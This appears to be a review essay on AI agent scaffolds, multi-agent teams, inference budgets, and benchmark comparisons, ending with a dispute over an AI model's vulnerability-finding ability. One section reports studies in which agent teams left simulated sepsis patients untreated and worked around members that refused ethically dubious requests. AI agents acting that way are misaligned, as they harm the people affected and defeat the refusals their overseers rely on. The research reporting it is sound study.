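On long tasks, an agent may lose track of what it has left to do. Fan and colleagues had the model keep a written plan, which the scaffold put back into the prompt at every turn. This raised their smallest model's success on SWE-bench Verified from 13.6% to 25.2%. Without the plan, 69% of that model's runs ended before it had edited a single file. For the two strongest models, success fell very slightly with the plan, but costs fell by about 30%, mostly because the models repeated fewer checks after an edit.

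Liu, by contrast, found that planning lowered scores on average. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Liu's version of planning was an instruction to break the task into parts, and a task of at most four steps hardly needs a plan.

The benefit of specialized coding tools also depends on the model. In 2024, the scaffold SWE-agent, which gave models purpose-built commands for viewing and editing code, scored 10.7 percentage points higher than a plain command line. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two current products, Claude Code and Codex, comparing each product's normal tools with a mostly command-line version and with a single tool for running code. Pass rates differed by less than three points. Costs differed more. The single tool was about 25% cheaper for Claude Code on calculation tasks and 20% cheaper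 for Codex on code repair, with no clear difference in the other two cases.

The largest model Fan and colleagues tested scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified with only a command line than with more tools (69.4% against 65.8%), at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command. The smallest model's score fell from 25.2% to 10.2%. On a second benchmark, two thirds of the smallest model's runs ended after it requested tools it no longer had, presumably out of habit from training. A mid-sized Mistral model lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified but did somewhat better on command-line tasks. So a stronger model can often manage with simpler tools, but this also depends on the kind of task.

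### Dividing the work among agents

A team of agents can split up a job that is too big for one context window and work on the parts at the same time. Agents can also check each other's work without having made the same assumptions. However, they learn about each other's work only through messages and shared files, which leave things out.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this precise. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team would produce from C. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

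I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Passing on a summary can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. An ideal single agent should therefore do at least as well as the team.

Real agents can escape this in two ways. First, models use long or cluttered contexts poorly, so a team of agents with short, clean contexts may make better use of the same material. Second, the theorem covers only messages derived from C, whereas team members with tools can bring in facts that C never contained. Tran and Kiela tested agents without tools on questions that require linking several facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. They report that the single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest.

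Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same compute on tasks that do need tools, and teams did better on some and worse on others. In financial analysis, where members can research different sources at the same time, a team with a central coordinator scored 63%, compared with 35% for a single agent. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent in relative terms. A single agent crafts an item in three moves: it looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts. The team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams also did slightly worse on software repair.

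The same study reports that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members work independently and 4.4 in teams with a central coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures create. The share of tasks failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Central checking helped on both measures, but it reduced the share of failed tasks by much less than the first two figures suggest.

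Teams look better when there is more money to spend. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild whole programs that they could run but whose code they couldn't read. Teams beat single agents but cost three to seven times as much. Helper agents were most useful before anyone wrote code, when they could investigate different parts of the original program's behaviour. A lead agent that delegated only this planning stage did as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Using more than four programmers or testers added little, and extra programmers left the lead agent with more files to fit together. Samway and colleagues did not give the single agent an equal budget, so their results are a better guide to how to run a team than to whether a team is the best use of the money.

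Commercial agents can now decide when to create helpers, but they don't always decide well. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks with this feature on and off. Turning it on changed the share of tasks fully solved by between −11.9 and +2.3 percentage points, depending on the product, and used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. The losses were large on small, self-contained bugs, where Claude Code's solve rate fell from 83% to 59%. On the program-rebuilding benchmark that Samway and colleagues used, Codex improved slightly, from passing 54% of tests on average to 58%.

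One failed run shows how a sensible division of labour can go wrong. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool with many separate commands. After 17 minutes, the lead agent divided 22 commands among 20 helpers and waited for all of them to finish, assuming each could take up to two hours. Two reported back before the deadline, but the lead didn't use their work while it waited for the rest. At the deadline, the program passed 92 of 440 tests, although some of the other helpers had already saved usable code.

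### When nobody checks the whole

Teams can also lose sight of a goal that isn't part of any one agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

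With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. They left many more simulated patients untreated but were cheaper to run, so the team had made a different trade-off rather than simply programmed worse. The gap did not consistently grow or shrink with model capability. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points.

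Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the cause is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents that had each written one module often never ran the whole program on patient data. Even when an agent saw the harm, it was more likely to leave the problem alone if it lay outside its own module. Across models, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in the news task.

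Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so this remedy may not work with other models.

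*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from an overlapping group, found that teams of agents can work around members that refuse a task. Teams working as business consultants received some ethically dubious requests. When certain agents refused, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Refusals explained only about a fifth of the ethical gap between single agents and teams, because the proposals that teams did write were also more harmful. Still, developers cannot assume that a model's refusals will stop a team of agents running on that model.

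## How large are the gains?

A gain of ten percentage points on a mathematics test may be a very different achievement from the same gain on a coding test, so nobody can rank methods by comparing their scores on different benchmarks. Researchers can instead estimate how much extra training would have had the same effect. Tom Davidson and three co-authors did this in 2023, in the study that Epoch AI summarised, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. Their numbers are still widely quoted, although they describe models that are several generations old. Newer studies mostly measure scores directly, over a range of inference budgets.

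### Gains measured in training compute

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an added method raises its score from p to p*. Let C′ be the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach p* without the method. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

Training new models just to find C′ would be very expensive, so Davidson and colleagues searched published results for cases where a smaller model with the method did better than a larger one without it. One case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Google had tested it on PaLM, a family of language models. On a set of school mathematics problems, the version with 62 billion weights did better with chain of thought than the version with 540 billion did without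 it. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, and training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the larger model took about 9 times as much (540/62). The gain is therefore about 9. But each answer needed up to ten times as much inference compute, because the model wrote more.

The same study gives a reason to doubt this figure. Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so it was weaker than its compute should have made it and easier to match. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that probably didn't have this fault, and most of the gains were between 1.2 and 2. The new tests also contained less mathematics, where chain of thought helps most. Without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on one test, so the calculation produced a meaningless gain of 0.05, even though chain of thought added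 more than ten points to the larger model's score.

Epoch AI reported that some enhancements improve performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, "at less than 1% the cost". But only three of the estimates in the paper's summary table involve no fine-tuning: putting solved examples in the prompt (more than 26 times on one benchmark), chain of thought (more than 9 times on many), and an agent scaffold called LATS (more than 10 times). The 1% covers only the one-off cost of adapting the model. With LATS, which combines tree search with reflection on past failures, GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval, but Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS used 80 times as much inference compute. The extra compute hardly matters to someone with one problem to solve, but it does to a company that answers millions of questions.

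The size of the gain also depends heavily on the task. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped as much as 26 times more training on one benchmark, but only about 2 times more on two others. A large factor can mean only that extra training does little for that task. If larger models do no better at all, even a tiny improvement counts as an infinite gain. The measure is undefined for many agents, because no model of any size can browse a website or run a command without tools. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their method does well. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in their individual estimates, but thought that together they showed cheap improvements equivalent to 10 to 100 times more training.

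These multipliers do not apply to current models. Reasoning models now write a chain of thought without being prompted, so their scores already include part of the 2023 gain.

### Do the gains multiply?

If one method is worth a factor of 20 and another a factor of 10, using both might be worth 200, or hardly more than 20 if they fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), nevertheless tried to add everything up, as part of work on risk assessment at the organisation SaferAI. They sorted the gains from five groups of methods from largest to smallest and combined them as

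total = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × …

where C₀ is the largest gain and M, between 0 and 1, sets how well the groups combine. They chose M = 0.6, which makes the total for gains of 20 and 10 about 80.

On this basis, the total grew about tenfold a year. It grew fourfold with M = 0.3 and about fortyfold with M = 0.8. Because M and many of the gains were guesses, the forecast is best read as an illustration of how much the total depends on how methods combine. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

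One result was encouraging. They expected LATS to make the simpler ReAct redundant, but on questions that require linking several facts, the two together did slightly better than multiplying their separate gains would predict (about 1,850 against 1,600). These figures are very fragile because they come from extending a straight line through just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 15 points apart and were assumed to differ tenfold in training compute. A 39-point improvement then becomes 10^(39/15), or about 400, and an error of five points would more than double it.

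Adding a method can even reduce the total gain, as it did in Liu's tests of agent components. Enhancements can presumably also improve any given model only so far. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible for any set of enhancements to make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommended experiments that track raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gain.

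### Scores at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in June 2026. They tested three models from Anthropic's Claude Opus series and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same simple ReAct scaffold on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback on whether its answers were correct, and five without.

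They report the results as a cumulative success curve, which shows the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time each has used t tokens:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × 1(κᵢ ≤ t).

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the score that attempt i eventually earns (1 or 0 on most benchmarks), and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that score. The last factor is 1 once t reaches κᵢ and 0 before that. Suppose three of five attempts succeed, after 400,000, 2 million and 6 million tokens. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 3 million and 60% for 10 million, so one set of long runs gives the result for every smaller budget.

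The curve cannot fall, because it counts a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. This scoring is lenient for agents working without feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though larger budgets had much the same effect.

The table compares the budgets that published evaluations usually allow with the much larger ones in this study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

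| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
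| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench appears to gain little only because its usual budget was already close to the study's limit. All six models were still improving when they reached the token limit, and the rate of improvement was similar to FrontierMath's, though a rate based on so small an increase is rough. HealthBench barely improved, even with more than 600 times its usual budget. The two largest average gains have margins of more than ten points either way, so "about 12 points" should not be taken as typical of any particular model.

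These gains also leave out much of the benefit of revising answers, because agents could already do that within the usual budget. Scores rose from the first answer to the best one by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, and 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, 90% of that improvement came within three answers, so a few revisions can help even on a benchmark where millions of extra tokens do not.

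In July, AISI reported a gain of about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, which looks quite different from McFadyen and colleagues' result. The main reason is the starting point. McFadyen and colleagues started counting at the upper end of the usual budgets for these benchmarks, and most of the improvement happens below that point. For SWE-Bench Pro, AISI's whole range lies below it.

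AISI's percentages are probably relative as well. It reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens. That can't mean 22 percentage points if the total rise from 64,000 tokens was only 12 points. A relative gain of 25% could be, for example, a rise from 53% to 66%, or 13 points. So the two publications are compatible, and someone who normally allows an agent 1 million tokens has much more to gain than someone who already allows 10 million.

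### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher average score can mean that a model solves new tasks or that it fails less often on the old ones. McFadyen and colleagues separated these possibilities with three measures:

- reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts
- reliability, the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within its reach
- efficiency, the number of output tokens it needs to solve one of those tasks.

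Suppose an older model can solve 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds in 60% of its attempts at them, while a newer model can solve 60 and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Leaving aside one-off successes, the average score doubles from 24% to 48%, because the number of tasks the model can solve grew by a factor of 1.5 and its reliability on them by a factor of 1.33.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models had greater reach on all five benchmarks and on a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Reliability improved on all of these except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The efficiency comparison could have been unfair to newer models, because the harder tasks they can solve may need more tokens, but the general pattern was similar on tasks that every model could solve.

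Newer models often gain more from a large token budget, partly because there are fewer tasks that they can't solve at any length. Extra tokens are wasted on such tasks. Newer models are also better at using a long attempt, which fits the earlier finding that they benefit less from starting over. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore miss part of the progress from one generation to the next. AISI's hacking tests at large budgets show the same pattern.

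However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Some of the FrontierMath gains may also come from the benchmark's public problems appearing in newer models' training data.

### How much recent progress came from longer reasoning?

A reasoning model's scores reflect both its extra training and its longer output. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimated the combined effect as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model's score. It based its estimates on a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's ordinary models. On graduate-level science questions, an ordinary model would need about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute to match OpenAI's first reasoning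 model, o1. Other comparisons gave gains of 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

Ho and Berg then looked at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the longer thinking. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain they credited to training came from the extra tokens.

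The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), used the same data to correct for this. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different output lengths and measured how far below it the older model fell. That gap is the benefit of training when output length is held constant. The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs.

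| Benchmark | Gain at the same length, in points | Gain from longer output, in points | Share from longer output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard school-competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice papers for a mathematics olympiad qualifier (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's. Scores rose roughly linearly as output length grew exponentially, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the length.

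As Ord recognises, the older model lacked the training to gain 28 points just by writing more. The numbers show how much of the improvement a user would lose by cutting the reasoning short, and therefore how much of it depends on paying for long reasoning with every question.

It is less clear whether this applies to "recent AI gains" in general. The calculation covers one pair of models from one company, and assumes that Anthropic trained the newer model from the older one. Ord wanted to see the comparison repeated between generations of reasoning models. McFadyen and colleagues' results partly provide that comparison, and suggest that using more tokens per task explains only part of the gains. Newer models did better than older ones under the same token limits, and often started to succeed with fewer tokens. However, the results do not separate the effect of reasoning training from that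 of other improvements.

### Is the cost rising too?

The research organisation METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has grown exponentially for years. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) asks how an agent's hourly cost is changing, meaning the cost of a task at the model's horizon divided by the time the task takes a person. If the cost of such a task grows faster than the horizon, the agent becomes less competitive with human workers even as its abilities improve.

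Reading from a METR chart, Ord found that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The longer tasks therefore cost roughly 25 times as much in total, though they were less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls "moderate evidence" of an exponential rise. The chart included few models, and its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on the older o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive.

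Dividing cost by horizon can also overstate an agent's hourly cost. The costs on the chart are spending limits per task, and the horizon depends partly on whether the model solves tasks much longer than the horizon. An agent that spends $20 on a four-hour task costs $5 an hour, but dividing that $20 by a two-hour horizon gives $10 an hour.

Agents look far cheaper in METR's records of individual runs. At public prices, GPT-5's median successful run on tasks of one to two hours cost $1.29. For recent models, successful runs on tasks near their time horizon cost around 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from model to model. Including failed runs, which may be more expensive, raises the cost for some reasoning models but doesn't produce a trend.

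These results can both be true if most solvable tasks are cheap to solve and the last few are very expensive. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, raising the token limit by 14 million per attempt added only 0.3 points. In that case, Ord's figures are a better guide to the cost of pushing a model to the limit of its ability, while the run records are a better guide to the cost of ordinary use.

The most expensive runs may become cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, not counting cheaper hardware. At that rate, a result that costs $350 today would cost about $39 in two years. Developers can also train new models on the successful output of long runs, so that those models need less reasoning to reach the same answer.

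Longer tasks may still be valuable enough to justify their higher cost. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, one participant doubted that a task twice as long is only twice as valuable, as a constant human wage implies. In reply to a later question, Ord said he expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026. He added that horizons might keep rising until then partly because of increased spending, and that a benchmark that ignores cost would not reveal this effect.

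## Does the gain come from the scaffold or from the model?

People who build agents disagree about whether the scaffold or the model matters more. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that when AI searches for software flaws, "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning the lasting advantage lies in the software and expertise around the model. The investor Tunguz goes further and calls the model inside such a system "interchangeable". If they are right, restricting access to a strong model achieves little, because a good scaffold around a cheap model will do much the same work.

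The opposite view is that better models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary. A strong model plans, checks its work and recovers from errors by itself, so a scaffold that does these things for it mostly makes it more expensive to run. This view fits a result from Fan and colleagues, whose largest model scored slightly higher with only a command line than with more tools.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the answer. Fort founded AISLE, whose product finds and fixes software flaws using other companies' models. Semgrep and Vidoc Security, which ran their own tests in the dispute described below, also sell security software. Anthropic and OpenAI sell models, though they also make the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. These interests are a reason to look closely at which comparison each company chose to run, though they don't make anyone's results wrong.

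### Adding a scaffold and swapping one

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the gain from adding a scaffold with the gain from replacing one good scaffold with another. A model without a scaffold can't run a test or open a file, so adding any working scaffold can make an impossible task possible. Switching between good scaffolds is a much smaller change, and there is no reason to expect the same gain.

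A scaffold that is badly connected to the test environment can be almost as bad as none. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A comparison between that scaffold and a rival could therefore have shown a gap of more than 50 points that had little to do with the design of either.

Small models also depend heavily on the scaffold. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) compared their own scaffold for models that run on a laptop with three open alternatives, using four models and scoring the finished work from 0 to 1. Theirs averaged 0.886, and the others 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other scaffolds stopped within two minutes, although they had at least ninety. The model had mostly quit or never properly started. Mingbird checks whether the requested files exist and work,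 and doesn't let the model finish if they don't. Turning off most of its completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 on tasks not used in designing it. This is better evidence than the comparison with other scaffolds, because developers usually know how to get the best out of their own product.

### Three scaffolds, seven models and many reruns

For larger models in polished scaffolds, published score gaps are often hard to interpret because the same agent's score varies from run to run. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of the same set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 percentage points. If scaffold A beats scaffold B by 4 points in one run each, the difference may be due to chance.

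They therefore compared each change of scaffold with a rerun of the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with a single command-line tool. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest.

No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, each of the three scaffolds came first with two models, and two scaffolds tied on the seventh model. The larger task set allowed firmer conclusions. In eight of its twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on the same model, the difference was small enough for Liu and Han to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. Claude Code is the most elaborate of the three scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent the least, but their average scores over four models differed by only 0.2 points.

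Average scores could hide a scaffold that does better on some tasks and worse on others, so the study also counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse. On the hard tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. When only one scaffold solved a task in the first run, that result usually did not repeat in the second.

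There were exceptions. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, apparently because of a small design choice. When a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs on the hard tasks, though the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

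Results differed much more between models than between scaffolds. In Claude Code, the weakest model solved 10 or 11 of the 45 hard tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37, while the widest gap between scaffolds on any one model was about 6 tasks. Liu and Han report a similar pattern on *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with one model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in one scaffold. Most of those scores came from single runs.

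These ratios depend on which scaffolds and models the researchers compared. Three mature scaffolds will differ little compared with seven models of very different strength. A study of similar models in scaffolds of uneven quality would make the scaffold look more important, and some studies report wide gaps between scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026), for example, reports a gap of 23.8 points across six scaffolds. So the model matters more for the choices a typical developer has today, but this isn't a general law about agents.

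Liu and Han also calculated how large a difference must be for such tests to detect it. With 45 tasks and one run each, a test detects a true gap of 13 points as statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a gap of 5 points about four times in five. Even with the larger set, a single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three scaffolds in its first run on those tasks, but in the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

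### Costs and exceptions

A scaffold can change the cost of a task without changing the score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more than the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But a scaffold that sends fewer tokens per step can still use more overall if the model takes more steps.

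In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scaffolds differed far more in token use than in success rate. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the same model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and the margin of error for even the 8-point gap reached zero. But one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose.

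That figure may be unreliable, because with one of the models Goose's total comes to fewer than 800 tokens per turn. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that sends its whole history back to the model each time. Vats and Golev say one possible cause is that scaffolds count tokens differently. OpenCode was also the cheapest scaffold for several of Liu and Han's models, so its cost in one study is a poor guide to its cost with another model.

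*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that strong models don't need much scaffolding. Starace published the predictions before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and combining facts. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, a team with a planner, an actor and a rater, and a scaffold that writes a plan before carrying it out.

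Contrary to one prediction, the leading models did not consistently depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was largest for Claude Opus 4.7, at 28 points, and was 6 points for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The team outperformed the plain loop with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's.

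Several features of the study probably widened the gaps. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool, so part of the difference may come from the tools. Half of the combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were missing some runs. The gap between the best and worst of three scores is also never negative, so random variation would produce a gap even if the scaffolds were identical.

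Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to save money. This may matter most, because a scaffold that makes the model write a plan could be replacing the reasoning it would otherwise have done. Similarly, when Liu and Han switched off a Qwen model's reasoning, mini-SWE-agent's score fell by 11 points, while the two fuller scaffolds did slightly better. Starace's results show that a stronger model can still need help from its scaffold, but they may overstate how much help current models need when allowed to reason.

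Two broader comparisons also found that results depend on how scaffold and model are paired. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four scaffolds with four models, repeated each task four times and analysed 52,168 runs. The ranking of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark. OpenCode came first overall, on a measure that gives credit only for runs that end normally and produce output the evaluator can grade. *A²E* (2026) ran nine scaffolds on GPT-5.6 Sol and found modest differences between them in web research and professional work, and no scaffold was best at everything.

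### Plain agents against specialised ones

Security researchers have built elaborate scaffolds for testing websites, with separate roles for agents, stored memory and ways of searching among possible approaches. Papers about these systems often pair a new scaffold with a newer model, so either could explain a higher score. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) measured how well ordinary coding agents do on a test also used for these scaffolds, a public set of 104 capture-the-flag exercises in web security.

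The coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Pi were each run twice with the same GPT-5 model. Codex was then run with two newer models.

| Agent and model | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved at least once | Solved both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | 74 |
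| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

In the first pass, Codex solved 12 or 13 more exercises than each of the other two, a statistically significant lead and larger than most of the gaps that Liu and Han found. Codex also worked for longer and cost more than twice as much per pass. It may also have an advantage because OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5. The table again shows why reruns matter. With nothing changed, Pi solved 12 fewer exercises in the second pass, a drop as large as its gap to Codex in the first. Codex solved 70 exercises in each pass, but it solved 11 only in the first and another 11 only in the second.

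The specialised systems still scored higher than plain Codex when the models were the same or nearly the same. One had a published score of 76.9% with GPT-5, compared with an average of 67.3% for Codex, and cost slightly less per exercise. Another scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, compared with 79.8% for Codex. Specialised instructions alone did not produce this benefit, as two versions of Codex with security advice in the prompt did worse than the ordinary one and cost more.

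Newer models made a bigger difference. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in the same plain agent raised the average by 25 points, from 67.3% to 92.3%. Dhakal and colleagues also raised the spending limit per exercise from $0.75 to $5, but GPT-5.5 still solved 89 of the 104 exercises for $0.75 or less each, so the larger budget explains only a small part of the gain.

The comparison with specialised systems is less reliable than the one between models. Dhakal and colleagues took the specialised systems' scores from other papers, and they had to repair about 40 of the exercises before running their own agents. The exercises are also public, so the training data for newer models may include discussions of them. Still, a general coding agent with GPT-5.2 scores nearly 80%, so a paper that reported only "our system with GPT-5.2 scores 85%" would leave readers to credit the scaffold with the whole score.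 Future papers on specialised scaffolds should include a plain agent with the same model as a control, which is easy to run.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it, citing its ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws the model found in well-tested software. A 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD became central to the dispute.

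The scaffold was simple. It ran Claude Code on an isolated copy of a project, with a short request to find a vulnerability. Each run focused on a different file, and the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws went first. A final agent checked the reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings.

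Fort responded by giving eight small or cheap models the one function that contained each flaw, with some context and, for OpenBSD, a hint about what to consider. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that activates only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time, but only one model fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. The "eight out of eight" result spread widely, often without mention of what Fort had given the models.

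Pointing a model at the right code removes most of the search. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the sound functions will produce about 500 false alarms and one correct report. The same model scores 100% if it sees only the flawed function.

Fort's follow-up shows that this worry is realistic. At a reader's suggestion, he gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and most still reported a flaw. Only one model judged both versions correctly in all three runs. Fort takes this as further support for his position, because a good scaffold has to filter out such mistakes. He acknowledges that the test did not cover searching a whole project, but argues that any well-designed scaffold, like Anthropic's, narrows the search before asking the model to judge the code. That is a fair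 point, but it means that the narrowing also needs to be tested.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this step by giving five models either the whole file or just the flawed function, eight times each. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode. In that test, the model divided the file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each one. The table shows these results alongside Fort's.

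| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort, eight cheap models | The flawed function, with context or hints | Found by 8 of 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The flawed function | Partly explained in 8 of 8 tries | Fully explained in 1 of 8, partly in 7 |
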